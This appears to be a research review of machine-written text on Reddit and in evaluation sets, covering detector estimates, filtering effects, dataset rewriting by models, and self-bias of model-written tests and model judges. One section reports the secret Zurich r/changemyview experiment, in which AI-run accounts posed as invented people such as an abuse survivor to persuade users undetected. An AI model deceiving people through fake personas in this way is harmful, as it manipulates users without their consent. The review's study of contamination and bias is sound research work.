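Ibrahim and Zaki found that advice communities on Reddit were getting as many posts as before ChatGPT, and asked whether machine-written posts had replaced human ones. If so, text in communities such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport should have become more machine-like than text in hobby communities such as r/knitting, where people mostly share projects and photos.

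Researchers averaged the Fast-DetectGPT scores of each community's posts in 2021–22 and in 2024–25, using 274,411 posts in all. The average fell by 0.102 in the informational communities and by 0.155 in the hobby communities, a difference of 0.053. To convert this difference into a share of machine-written posts, they divided 0.053 by the gap between the scores of known machine text and human text. GPT-4o's posts scored 2.48 above human posts, which gives a share of 2.1%. GLM-5.2's posts scored 1.56 above human posts, which gives 3.4%.

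So the machine-written share of posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby communities. We can't tell from this difference how large either increase was. It would be the same if machines had written 3% of informational posts and no hobby posts, or 18% and 15%. The difference is also quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 4.1 points using GPT-4o's gap and 0.3 to 6.5 using GLM-5.2's.

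The change in one group's average score can't be used to measure the total share of machine-written posts. Such posts should have raised the averages, but every average fell. The drop in hobby communities was as large as the drop from removing GPT-4o's posts from a collection where they made up 6%, but in 2021–22 there were no GPT-4o posts to remove. Something else about Reddit changed, such as its vocabulary or the kinds of posts people made, and it affected the scores more than a few percentage points of machine text would. Comparing the groups removes this drift only if it affected both equally.

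Posts got longer. The share with at least 200 characters, the minimum for scoring, rose from 21% to 42% among hobby posts and from 54% to 75% in informational communities. Ibrahim and Zaki reweighted the posts to keep the earlier mix of lengths and got nearly the same difference, 0.055. When they kept only posts of at least 500 characters, the estimate rose to between 3.5 and 5.6 points, consistent with Pangram's finding that machine writing is more common in longer posts.

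The emotional support communities, which include r/relationship_advice and r/offmychest, are closer to what a sycophancy test uses. Their extra increase was between 3.0 and 4.8 points. The extra increase was between 5.0 and 7.9 points in communities for casual curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, but there were only six of these communities.

The 223,775 comments showed no such increase. With the Binoculars detector, which works better on replies, the machine share in informational communities changed by 0.5 points less than in hobby communities, with an interval from 3.0 less to 2.2 more. This fits Pangram's finding that replies are mostly human. But the test would also show no difference if machine replies had become equally common in both groups, or if people mostly used models whose replies the detectors miss.

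### A strict threshold and some doubtful peaks

The largest study of Reddit also has the strictest criteria for flagging text. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, collected everything posted in 51 popular subreddits from 2022 to 2024. They kept only texts of at least 250 tokens (roughly 190 words), which left 9.0 million of 38 million comments and 2.1 million of 4.1 million posts. They flagged a text only if Fast-DetectGPT gave at least a 99% probability that a machine had written it.

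The paper describes the result as a marginal presence and gives no overall percentage, but an upper limit can be calculated from its breakdown. The discussion communities supplied 16% of the long comments and 21% of the flagged ones, so their rate was about 1.3 times the average. None of them exceeded 1.28% in any month, so the average for all 51 subreddits must have been below 1%. For posts, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of a little over 1%.

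This low figure could reflect very different amounts of machine-written text. Suppose the detector flagged 0.9% of comments and, at this threshold, caught only 10% of machine-written ones. If it wrongly flagged 0.2% of human comments, the true share of machine-written comments would be about 7%. If it wrongly flagged 0.8%, the true share would be about 1%. La Cava and colleagues say that the method can't determine exactly how common machine-written text is, and that lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% doubles the estimate. They take this as a sign that real use is more common than they report. They may be right, but a lower threshold also flags more human texts, so the doubling alone doesn't prove it.

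The study is better known for its peaks, which reach almost 9%. The highest for comments was 8.46%, in r/teenagers in February 2023. This is probably the least trustworthy number in the study, because the detector, Fast-DetectGPT, was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT existed. When the researchers read some of these early comments, they found unpunctuated, repetitive text and concluded that primitive text generators had written it. A simpler explanation is that teenagers sometimes post the same silly phrase over and over, which Fast-DetectGPT would flag because repetition is easy to predict.

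Among posts, the highest share was 7.53%, in r/socialism in the last quarter of 2022. ChatGPT was available for only about a third of that quarter, so to account for the whole figure, it would have had to write over a fifth of the community's long posts in December, within weeks of its release. False positives or a small sample are more likely explanations. The study's charts include communities with as few as one long post a day, where 7.5% of a quarter's long posts is about seven posts.

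The peaks of 7.69% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.33% in r/askscience are harder to dismiss because both came in July 2023, when chatbots were already popular. That summer, many communities restricted posting to protest Reddit's new prices for access to its data. With fewer people commenting, the same number of machine-written comments would have made up a larger share.

### Which communities, and how many votes

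La Cava and colleagues conclude that machine text is more common in communities for technical knowledge and for social support, but their comment totals support this only for technical knowledge. Information-seeking communities supplied 18% of the long comments and 30% of the flagged ones, a rate well above average. Social-support communities, a category that includes r/relationship_advice and r/AITAH, supplied 50% of the long comments but only 27% of the flagged ones, about half the average rate. Within that category, flagged comments appeared fairly regularly in r/GetMotivated and r/lifehacks but hardly ever in r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth.

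A small number of accounts produced most of the flagged text. In an average community, at most about 2% of users had a flagged comment in any month, and between 10% and 40% of those users' comments were flagged. Researchers who still have the account names could therefore catch some missed machine text by checking these accounts' other comments more closely.

La Cava and colleagues also compared the vote scores of flagged and unflagged comments in 102 combinations of subreddit and month. They found no consistent difference in 76, and flagged comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26. Ten of those 25 were months in r/relationship_advice, where a flagged comment outscored a randomly chosen unflagged one 28 percentage points more often than it scored lower. If that is right, machine text is more common among top comments in advice communities than among comments in general, and a test builder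 who uses top comments would collect a larger share of it than the overall prevalence.

The evidence for this is fairly weak, however. Seven of the 26 cases are from r/teenagers, starting in April 2022, so at least some concern text that no chatbot wrote. The r/relationship_advice cases start in December 2022 and are more credible. But the researchers matched comments only by community and month, and flagged comments in support communities were longer, averaging 339 words compared with 265. Voters may have been rewarding longer answers.

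Results for posts were mixed. Flagged posts scored higher than human ones in four quarters in r/AITAH, a more loosely moderated relative of r/AmITheAsshole, but lower in r/tifu, r/changemyview, r/writing and r/CryptoCurrency. On Medium, Sun and colleagues found that flagged articles got an average of 69 likes, compared with 128 for other articles. Readers don't consistently prefer or avoid machine text, so a builder would have to check each community.

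### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement between estimates disappears when posts and replies are counted separately. For Reddit replies, the corrected figure from Sun and colleagues is about 1% in mid-2024, and Pangram found about 2% in 2026. The share for posts seems to have grown quickly, from a few percent in 2024 to between 10% and 20% in 2025 and 2026. Studies whose data end in 2024 missed most of this growth, so they are not reliable estimates of Reddit today.

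The machine-written share of a collection that spans several years also depends on the age of the text. In Bestvater and colleagues' sample of webpages from July 2026, 10% showed signs of machine authorship, but among pages published after ChatGPT's release the share was over a third. An evaluation set drawn evenly from fifteen years of a forum would likewise have a low overall share, with nearly all of its machine-written items among the newest.

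These estimates also differ in what they count as machine-written. The detector of Sun and colleagues was trained to flag human text polished by AI, and the r/ADHD count includes mixed posts. Pangram's platform figures cover only text that it considers fully machine-written, so someone who needs the wording to be human should expect more unsuitable items than those figures suggest.

A researcher who collects long Reddit posts from 2026 without filtering should plan for 10% to 20% of them to be machine-written or heavily machine-edited. For replies of at least 50 words, 2% to 5% is a sensible guess, but it is much less certain because detectors are most likely to miss replies written by the newest models. There is no reliable estimate for shorter replies, which make up a large part of most threads.

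| Estimate | Text | Period | Method | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45% flagged, about 1% after correction (Sun and colleagues) | Reddit comments | July 2024 | Trained detector | Too low if it misses casual replies |
| 39% at the peak, later about 20% (Sun and colleagues) | Quora answers | August 2023, autumn 2024 | Same detector | Probably slightly too low |
| Under 1% overall, with peaks up to 8.5% (La Cava and colleagues) | Reddit comments of at least 250 tokens | 2022 to 2024 | Fast-DetectGPT with a 99% threshold | Overall share probably too low, highest peaks probably too high |
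| 2 to 3 points more than in hobby communities (Ibrahim and Zaki) | Posts in informational subreddits | 2021–22 against 2024–25 | Change in average detector score | Could be off either way, and says nothing about the total |
| No extra rise (Ibrahim and Zaki) | Comments in the same subreddits | Same | Same, with two detectors | Would miss replies by the least detectable models |
| 6%, then 21% (*r/ADHD*) | Posts of more than 50 words in one subreddit | 2024, then 2025 | Pangram on 100 posts a year | Either way, because the sample is small |
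| 11.6% of posts, about 2% of replies (Pangram, reported by PPC Land) | Reddit items of at least 50 words | April to June 2026 | Browser extension | Probably too low, especially for replies |

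## How does machine text get into an evaluation set?

Machine text can get into an evaluation set through the people who post, answer and vote on a forum, or through the researchers who turn forum posts into test items. The researchers' part is better documented because they describe it in their papers. For forum users, there is one well-documented case, a secret experiment on r/changemyview. Beyond that, the evidence is mostly plausible motives, without good counts of how often users act on them.

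### Why people post machine-written text

A Reddit account earns karma, a public score based on how other users vote on its posts and comments. Some communities turn away accounts with little karma, so spammers have a reason to build it up, for example by posting stories about a cruel mother-in-law. Other people post such stories because they enjoy the attention. Both groups can now have a chatbot write the story in seconds. How many do so is unknown.

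Companies have a different motive. AI search engines and chatbots draw on Reddit, and according to Tech Brew's *The front page of the internet has an AI slop problem*, brands reportedly use AI to fill the site with mentions of their products so that these systems will repeat them. Such posts presumably gather in threads about products such as mattresses or accounting software, so they would be more likely to contaminate a test of product advice than one of marriage advice.

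Tech Brew also reports that Reddit uses language models to catch about 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day. That figure doesn't measure machine-written text, since people write spam too and Reddit must miss some. But it suggests that a researcher who downloads the newest posts may get some that Reddit or the moderators would have removed within a week.

Many people who post machine-edited text probably want help with spelling, or with writing in English when they think in Spanish, and don't mean to deceive anyone. The r/ADHD sample fits this, since Pangram labelled a third of the flagged posts from 2025 as a mixture of human and machine writing. But a detector can't show why someone used a chatbot, and a mixed post could also be a machine-written story that a person touched up.

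### The r/changemyview experiment

On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI-run accounts to comment on 1,061 of these posts. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method.

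A language model first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, language models were given only the post. In the personalised treatment, they were also given the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" treatment, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on past comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the program generated 16 candidate replies, and a judge model picked the winner in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay centred on about 15 minutes.

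The researchers had 478 posts left after dropping those that disappeared from the forum. Posters gave deltas to 16.8% of the generic replies, 18.0% of the personalised ones and 9.0% of the community-aligned ones, compared with 2.7% of ordinary direct replies. The accounts collected over 10,000 karma. The researchers report that no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the experiment produced more than 1,700 comments. Some accounts used invented identities, including a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. One comment, in the voice of a man abused as a teenager, is about 400 words long and includes a "lol" and a closing smiley. It would pass any ordinary length filter, and a researcher reading it would have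 little reason to doubt that a person wrote it.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers admitting that they had broken the forum's rule against AI comments and arguing that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators said the lead researcher had received a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. It later said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

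The case shows that machine-written replies can pass as human for months and earn deltas, the forum's own mark of quality. Retraction Watch notes that OpenAI used r/changemyview content to test how persuasive its models are. A copy of the forum from those months could contain about 70 machine-written replies with deltas, if the three treatments had equal numbers of posts. The moderators listed the accounts, so a builder of an evaluation set can remove their comments by name, but spammers don't usually provide such a list.

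### How filters and votes can raise the machine share

An evaluation set is rarely a random sample of a forum. If machine-written items pass the builder's filter more often than human ones do, the filter raises their share. Let s be the machine share on the forum, a the fraction of machine-written items that pass, and b the fraction of human items that pass. The machine share of the finished set is then

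sa / [sa + (1 − s)b]

Suppose a builder wants examples of persuasive human arguments and keeps only replies that earned a delta. If machines wrote 1% of all replies and earned deltas at the same rate as the generic replies in the Zurich experiment, they would supply 6% of the set. At the rate of the community-aligned replies, they would supply 3.3%. The experiment measured the delta rates, but the 1% is an assumption. A chatbot's first attempt would also probably earn deltas less often than the experiment's replies, which were winners of 16-way tournaments.

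In Pangram's browsing data, Reddit items of over 250 words were about four times as likely as shorter ones to be machine-written. A builder who accepts only long posts therefore starts with a larger share of machine text, if the chosen community resembles Reddit as a whole. The size of this effect in any particular evaluation set is an inference, because measuring it would require counting machine-written items before and after filtering.

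A low minimum length has much less effect. *HumanLLM* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large collection for training and testing models that imitate individual people, which includes Reddit posts only if they have at least 300 characters. That is about 55 words, so the rule removes one-liners but keeps many ordinary short posts.

They applied the same minimum length to tweets, which may have unintentionally favored tweets posted after ChatGPT's release. Twitter limited ordinary tweets to 280 characters and didn't let paying users write longer ones until February 2023. A tweet of 300 characters is therefore either from after ChatGPT's release or an older one whose links and formatting codes inflated the count.

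The effect of popularity thresholds is harder to judge. La Cava and colleagues found that flagged comments often outscored others in r/relationship_advice, but their results for posts were mixed, so a vote threshold could raise or lower the machine share. Chatbots have an advantage in speed, because the top comment on r/AmITheAsshole is usually an early one and a chatbot can write a full answer in seconds. But speed doesn't explain the Zurich result, because the AI replies still did better when the researchers controlled for timing.

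The thresholds are often very low. A Reddit post starts with one point, so the minimum score of 2 in *HumanLLM* requires one net vote from another account, and O'Brien's minimum of 3 requires two. Anyone can cast those votes from a couple of spare accounts or buy them. Lei and colleagues also required two comments, which the poster could write too. These rules remove posts that nobody noticed, but passing them is weak evidence that many people valued a post.

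Changing a verdict on r/AmITheAsshole would take many more votes, because the winning comment has to outscore every other comment in a busy thread. Few people would pay to settle a stranger's quarrel, so purchased votes are probably a bigger problem where someone has a product to sell. This is a guess from motives, since a downloaded post includes its score but not who voted.

### Researchers who rewrite the posts

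Even if people wrote and judged everything on the forum, the builder of an evaluation set may run the text through a language model before publishing it. Cheng and colleagues openly describe doing this for ELEPHANT's flipped posts, which retell a quarrel from the other side. They began with 2,000 posts whose writers the crowd had judged not to be in the wrong. GPT-4o first judged whether the other person was clearly in the wrong, then rewrote the suitable posts from that person's perspective. This left 1,591 pairs of original and flipped posts.

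The published instruction is for GPT-4o to replace "Am I the asshole" with "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" But in the published examples, the wrongdoer asks about their own behaviour, as in "AITA for going out for a much-needed night with my coworkers". If some items do follow the instruction, a model that answers "not the asshole" may be clearing the original poster, in agreement with the crowd, and would still be scored as sycophantic. Anyone who reuses the set should check which question each flipped post contains.

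*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that GPT-4o also lost important details in 52% of the posts it flipped, and that using only the faithful versions lowered the measured sycophancy rate by 13 percentage points. This was a five-week student project, so the exact numbers need confirmation. The problem is separate from machine wording, because a person retelling the stories carelessly would also lose details.

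Later studies reuse these items. Yang and colleagues used all 1,591 pairs, and Klem and Peters used 1,000. Both papers describe the second half of each pair as the same conflict from the other party's perspective, without mentioning that GPT-4o wrote it. A reader who knows only the later papers could easily assume that two people had each described their side of the conflict.

*HumanLLM* took rewriting much further. Lei and colleagues chose Reddit and three other sources for their authentic, spontaneous records of everyday life. They removed posts by bots, but this doesn't catch people who paste in chatbot text. Then they had Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, rewrite every retained text to remove web addresses, formatting codes and non-English passages, and to replace private details such as home addresses with invented ones. The same model rated the texts, and the researchers kept only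 those it rated high-quality and harmless. About 6% of the original Reddit posts remained after all the filters.

To count as high-quality, a text had to contain detailed personal experiences, inner thoughts and social behaviour. Chatbots usually include these when asked to write a Reddit story, so the rating may have favoured machine-written posts, though it's not known whether it did.

Llama then wrote profiles of the users, scenarios based on their posts, and questions and answers about what the users did or felt. Another model, Qwen 2.5, scored the results and rejected about 60% of the scenarios and 40% of the question-and-answer items. A model chose most of the words in the remaining items, though a person may have supplied the events.

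One of the tests asks a model to imitate a user's writing style. The test is fair if Llama only deleted web addresses from the user's text, but if it also smoothed the grammar and replaced odd word choices, a model could do well by writing more like Llama. Lei and colleagues have both versions of each text, so they could compare the two to see how much Llama changed.

Some sets take only their topics from social media. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) started with 300 prompts about romantic problems that people discuss on TikTok, Instagram, X and Reddit, and turned each into eight versions, such as a question, a command and a statement. A typical prompt describes, in two short sentences, somebody who has kept quiet about problems to avoid a fight and isn't sure that silence is the better choice. It is much tidier than a real request for advice. In their description of the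 data, the researchers don't say whether people or a model did the rewording.

### Annotators who use chatbots

Builders also pay people to write prompts and answers or to label them. Workers paid a fixed amount per item can earn more by using a chatbot to work faster. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers they hired to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model. They hired only 44 people, for a task well suited to chatbots, so the rate could be quite different for other work.

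A label copied from a model is even harder to notice than a copied answer, because there is no prose to examine. It could also make a test look more reliable than it is. Most of the sycophancy studies use a model such as GPT-4o as the judge and check it against human labels. If the annotators had asked GPT-4o for those labels, agreement would be high but wouldn't show that the judge matches human judgment. There is no sign of this in the ELEPHANT checks, where the annotators were experts rather than anonymous workers paid per item.

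### Eight recent evaluation sets

Two other studies are useful comparisons because they include forum text from 2026. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models criticise a post less when it seems to come from the user than when it seems to be about somebody else. *Listening to the Workforce* (Sammour, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested how well a language model classifies building workers' attitudes to safety.

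| Evaluation | Text and dates | Authorship check described | Model rewriting described | How the researchers present the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, first version | 3,027 advice questions from studies published 2023 to 2025; 4,000 r/AmITheAsshole posts from collections published in 2020 and 2024 | None | None | Real-world advice questions and crowd judgments |
| Cheng and colleagues, ELEPHANT | The same advice questions; r/AmITheAsshole posts from the same collections; r/Advice statements from a 2020 corpus | None | GPT-4o wrote half of each flipped pair | All prompts human-written except the flipped posts |
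| Yang and colleagues | All four ELEPHANT sets | None | Inherits the flipped posts | Crowdsourced answers as the human baseline |
| Klem and Peters | 1,000 posts and 1,000 flipped pairs from ELEPHANT | None | Inherits the flipped posts | Conflicts that Reddit users describe |
| Lei and colleagues | Reddit, Twitter, Blogger and Amazon, with no cutoff date among the filters | Removal of bot accounts | Llama 3.3 rewrote all retained texts and wrote new items from them | Authentic, spontaneous behaviour |
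| Li and colleagues | 200 older r/AmITheAsshole posts; 400 r/TrueUnpopularOpinion posts, the newest available in March 2026 | None | None, posts used verbatim | Authentic user-generated content |
| Choi and colleagues | 300 prompts on social media themes, no dates given | None | Eight versions of each prompt, by an unnamed writer | Issues found on social media |
| Sammour and colleagues | r/Construction, December 2025 to February 2026; r/Roofing, September 2016 to February 2026 | Fast-DetectGPT, which flagged nothing | None | Workers' own conversations |

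The assurance that ELEPHANT's prompts are human-written, apart from the flipped ones, is credible for the r/AmITheAsshole posts because most of them probably predate ChatGPT. It doesn't cover the human answers, which matter just as much for the baseline. Three of the four studies that supplied the open-ended questions appeared in 2024 or 2025, so some of their answers could be recent. For the r/AmITheAsshole posts, Cheng and colleagues fetched the top comments from Reddit when they built the set. Those comments are probably about as old as the posts, but Reddit users can edit old comments, so a comment's date can only be confirmed from its own record.

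Li and colleagues' 400 newer posts are more likely to include machine-written text. Assuming r/TrueUnpopularOpinion resembled the rest of Reddit in Pangram's data, machines wrote about 12 of the posts if all were short, or about 52 if all were long. Moderators also had less time to remove anything, because the study took the newest posts. Each post appears in both conditions the study compares, so machine authorship alone is unlikely to have created the main result. Comparisons between the two forums are less reliable because they also compare old text with new.

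### What a detector result of zero is worth

Sammour and colleagues did more checking than most. They used Fast-DetectGPT to screen 1,800 posts and comments from r/Construction and 10,346 from r/Roofing. They counted any score above 0.5 as AI-generated and required at least 50 tokens for a reliable score. No item in either dataset scored above 0.5, but about 97% of the items were comments, which this detector handles badly.

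It is suspicious that the detector flagged none of the 12,146 items. Even if people wrote them all, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human text should have flagged about 120, and one that wrongly flags 0.1% should have flagged about 12. Getting no flags would be unlikely unless the false positive rate was below about 0.025%. Yet the same detector flagged Reddit comments from before ChatGPT even when La Cava and colleagues required a 99% probability. The construction study's threshold of 0.5 is far looser if it is a probability, and looser still if it is the detector's raw score, on which human news passages average around 0.

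The 50-token minimum may have left many short comments unscored, or the detector's settings may have produced unusually low scores. Either way, a screen that produced no false positives on thousands of informal comments probably couldn't detect much machine text.

Some arithmetic shows how little the zero rules out. If machines wrote a share s of n texts and the detector catches a fraction D of those, the chance of no correct flags is roughly (1 − sD)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when s is about 3/(nD), so larger shares are unlikely. For the 1,800 items from r/Construction, take the estimated detection rates for replies when Fast-DetectGPT flags 1% of human text:

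| Model that wrote the replies | Detection rate | Largest machine share consistent with no flags |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | about 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2% | about 8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1% | about 17% |

The real limits must be higher, because a detector set to avoid false positives also misses more machine text. Pangram estimated that only about 2% of Reddit replies were machine-written, so the zero result is consistent with a similar rate here, or with one several times higher. It's also consistent with no machine text at all, since roofers may well have little use for a chatbot when discussing their work.

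A better check would be to mix in 100 chatbot-written comments about roofing and count how many the detector catches. If it caught 80, finding nothing among the original comments would be good evidence that few or none were machine-written, but the same result would be uninformative if it caught none.

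## Are machine-written test questions easier, and do they favour the model that wrote them?

When researchers deliberately use a language model to write test questions, the questions are often easier than human-written ones and often slightly favour the model that wrote them, though there are exceptions to both. Most of the evidence comes from tests of ability, where answers are right or wrong, so only some of it applies to machine-written forum posts that end up in an evaluation set by accident.

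### Two reading tests with a new author

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two human-written tests that ask questions about Wikipedia passages. DROP tests whether a model can count, compare and calculate with the numbers in a passage, and CondaQA tests whether it understands negation. In one CondaQA passage, a man loses nearly everything he owns in a fire but still has a guitar and a car. An edited version adds the guitar to the losses, which changes the answer to whether he could still use it. Each question comes with four versions of its passage, and a model passes the "bundle" only if it answers correctly for all four.

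The original instructions for human writers worked badly as prompts, so the researchers rewrote them over several rounds. In the final procedure, GPT-4-Turbo wrote eight candidate questions per passage, and further model calls filtered out those that broke the rules. One of the researchers judged 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid. Sixteen other language researchers then compared human and machine-written items in random order. They judged 65% of the machine-written CondaQA questions and 58% of the human-written ones valid.

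To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept only machine-written items that one of them considered valid and at least two of three crowd workers answered the same way. People therefore supplied the answer key. The table gives each model's score on the human version, then on the machine-written one. The DROP score gives partial credit.

| Model | CondaQA questions | CondaQA bundles | DROP questions |
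|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (the author) | 76.7, then 79.7 | 39.5, then 45.5 | 59.3, then 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8, then 84.1 | 37.2, then 47.7 | 61.7, then 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4, then 83.1 | 41.9, then 52.3 | 74.3, then 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0, then 81.4 | 51.2, then 36.4 | 50.5, then 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7, then 76.3 | 39.5, then 38.6 | 57.9, then 75.8 |

On average, the models scored 7 points higher on the machine-written questions than on the human-written ones for CondaQA, and 21 points higher for DROP. The DROP gap is probably inflated, because the comparison used only human questions that already had edited versions, and those seem to be unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test, close to its 84.8 on the machine-written version. The researchers also describe removing ambiguous questions only from the machine-written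 sets, which would make those sets look easier.

The models ranked differently on the two versions of CondaQA. GPT-4o went from last to first on single questions, and Llama went from first to last on bundles. But each version had only about 44 bundles, so each bundle score has a margin of error of about ±15 points, and much of the reshuffling could be chance. On DROP, all five models kept the same order. GPT-4-Turbo didn't benefit much from having written the questions, since three of the other four models gained more on CondaQA.

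### Easier questions elsewhere, and some harder ones

The study closest to the forum case is probably *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025), which tested chatbots that answer questions from a collection of documents. It used four sets of human questions, two of them from people using assistants built by the software company Pega, and had GPT-4o write new questions about the same documents. The chatbots consistently did worse on the human questions. Real users often asked something general or vague, while GPT-4o tended to ask about details, such as which award an actor won at a particular film festival.

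A question with too much detail can give away its answer. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had 13 models write questions about short passages. One question asks what year the French navy defended a fortress, and also gives the fortress's name, location and strategic purpose. Longer questions like this tended to be easier, and every model scored near 100% on the questions GPT-4.1 mini wrote. Length can't be the only reason, because GPT-4-Turbo's CondaQA questions were easier than the human ones even though they were shorter, averaging 18 words compared with 27.

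Models can also write harder tests. *YourBench* (2025) used models to write new questions for seven subjects from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, and the tested models scored lower on them than on the originals. Training leakage may explain part of this, because MMLU has been public for years. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tested 13 models on documents that contradicted each other. The models recognised 36% of the natural contradictions and 32% of the synthetic ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Their answers were less faithful to the documents on the synthetic items, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.83 on the natural ones, but there were only 27 natural items.

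### How to measure self-bias

A test that is easier for every model can still be a fair comparison. Self-bias is the extra advantage that a model has on a test it wrote itself. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measure it by comparing the model with a group of reference models:

relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test

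Suppose A, B and C are three models that also serve as the reference group, and B writes a new test.

| Model | Human test | Relative score | B's test | Relative score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 1.10 | 82% | 1.025 | −0.075 |
| B | 60% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.075 | +0.075 |
| C | 54% | 0.90 | 72% | 0.90 | 0 |

The average score rises from 60% to 80%, so B's test is easier. C gains 18 points, but its relative score stays the same because its score rose in proportion to the average. B's self-bias of 0.075 is enough to move it from second place to first.

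Yuan and colleagues had seven models write maths and language-understanding tests. The average self-bias was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 60%, a model would gain about 6 points on its own maths test and 3.5 points on its own language-understanding test. Figures for individual models are less reliable than these averages, because some models had probably trained on the human-written tests. That raises their scores on those tests, which makes their self-bias look too small and other models' self-bias look too large.

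### Writing the test and judging the answers

On open-ended tasks, the model that wrote the questions often judges the answers too, and models tend to prefer their own answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, separated the bias from writing the test from the bias from judging it, using translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translate 200 texts per language, and varied who wrote the texts and who scored the translations.

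Their measure of self-bias differs from Yuan and colleagues'. It compares a model's rank when it writes the test or does the judging itself with its rank when the other two models do so. The table shows how many places higher a model ranked, out of three, under its own test or judging.

| Writer of the texts | Judge of the translations | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | A separate scoring program | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
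| People | The model | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| The model | The same model | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Writing the texts gave each model a small advantage even with an independent judge. When a model both wrote the texts and did the judging, each of the three always ranked itself first. Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and judging compound. The combined bias is larger than the bias from writing alone for all three models, but for Gemini and GPT-4.1 it is smaller than the bias from judging alone. The bias from judging alone was measured on different, human-written texts, so that second comparison is only rough.

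The models write Aymara and Bemba badly. In 22% of Gemini's texts in these languages, the same few words kept repeating, and Gemini was better than its rivals at cleaning up its own broken text in translation. When the models wrote in English for translation into Aymara or Bemba, the advantage a model got from having written the text shrank to less than 0.1 places. That result is more relevant here because most Reddit posts are in English.

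Xu and colleagues also had the models write and judge open-ended chat questions. In English, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias. GPT-4.1 still ranked itself 0.2 places too high, about the same as in Bemba, so a model's fluency in a language doesn't always remove self-bias.

### Where the advantage comes from

Familiar phrasing seems to matter little, though it is the obvious explanation for any advantage a model has on its own questions. Yuan and colleagues tested it by having each model reword human questions while keeping the human answers. To test the effect of the model's choice of topics, they had OpenAI's o3-mini reword and answer its questions in place of people. Finally, they kept the human questions and let the model supply the answer key.

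| Part that the model supplied | Bias in maths | Bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The answer key accounts for most of the bias. If a model puts a wrong answer in the key, it later gets a mark for repeating the mistake, while a model that answers correctly loses one. On average, o3-mini judged about 12% of the models' answer keys wrong. Wrong keys can't explain why the new CondaQA and DROP questions were easier, since people supplied those answers.

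*Synthetic Hospital* (2026) found similarly little effect from wording. Kimi K2.5 had written the paper's fictional patient records, so the researchers had GPT-5.3 reword some of them without changing the medical content. Kimi's scores changed by 0.034 on average, much like those of Claude Opus 4.6 (0.028) and GLM-5 (0.037), and GPT did worse on its own wording.

A lack of unusual cases may be another cause. Xu and colleagues picked the 50 most repetitive and the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts in Aymara and Bemba. With the independent judge, Gemini's advantage was 0.24 places on the repetitive texts and 0.17 on the varied ones. GPT-4.1's fell from 0.30 to 0.20, and Claude's disappeared. This is fairly good evidence that variety reduces the advantage, although the effect may be smaller in English, where the models' texts were already more varied.

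A model might also avoid questions it can't answer. When Xu and colleagues asked models to write a translation along with each text, the models produced texts that they translated better. On Bemba, Gemini's error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7, but GPT-4.1's fell only from 5.3 to 4.8 and Claude's from 4.1 to 3.9. Models can also write questions they can't answer, as GPT-4-Turbo did when it got a fifth of its own CondaQA questions wrong.

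Models may be poor judges of difficulty. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports that language models struggled to identify the hard questions in a large reading and writing exam, and that GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. A model that can't tell which questions are hard will have trouble writing hard ones on request, though questions that students find hard may be easy for a model.

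### Tests that rank models alike

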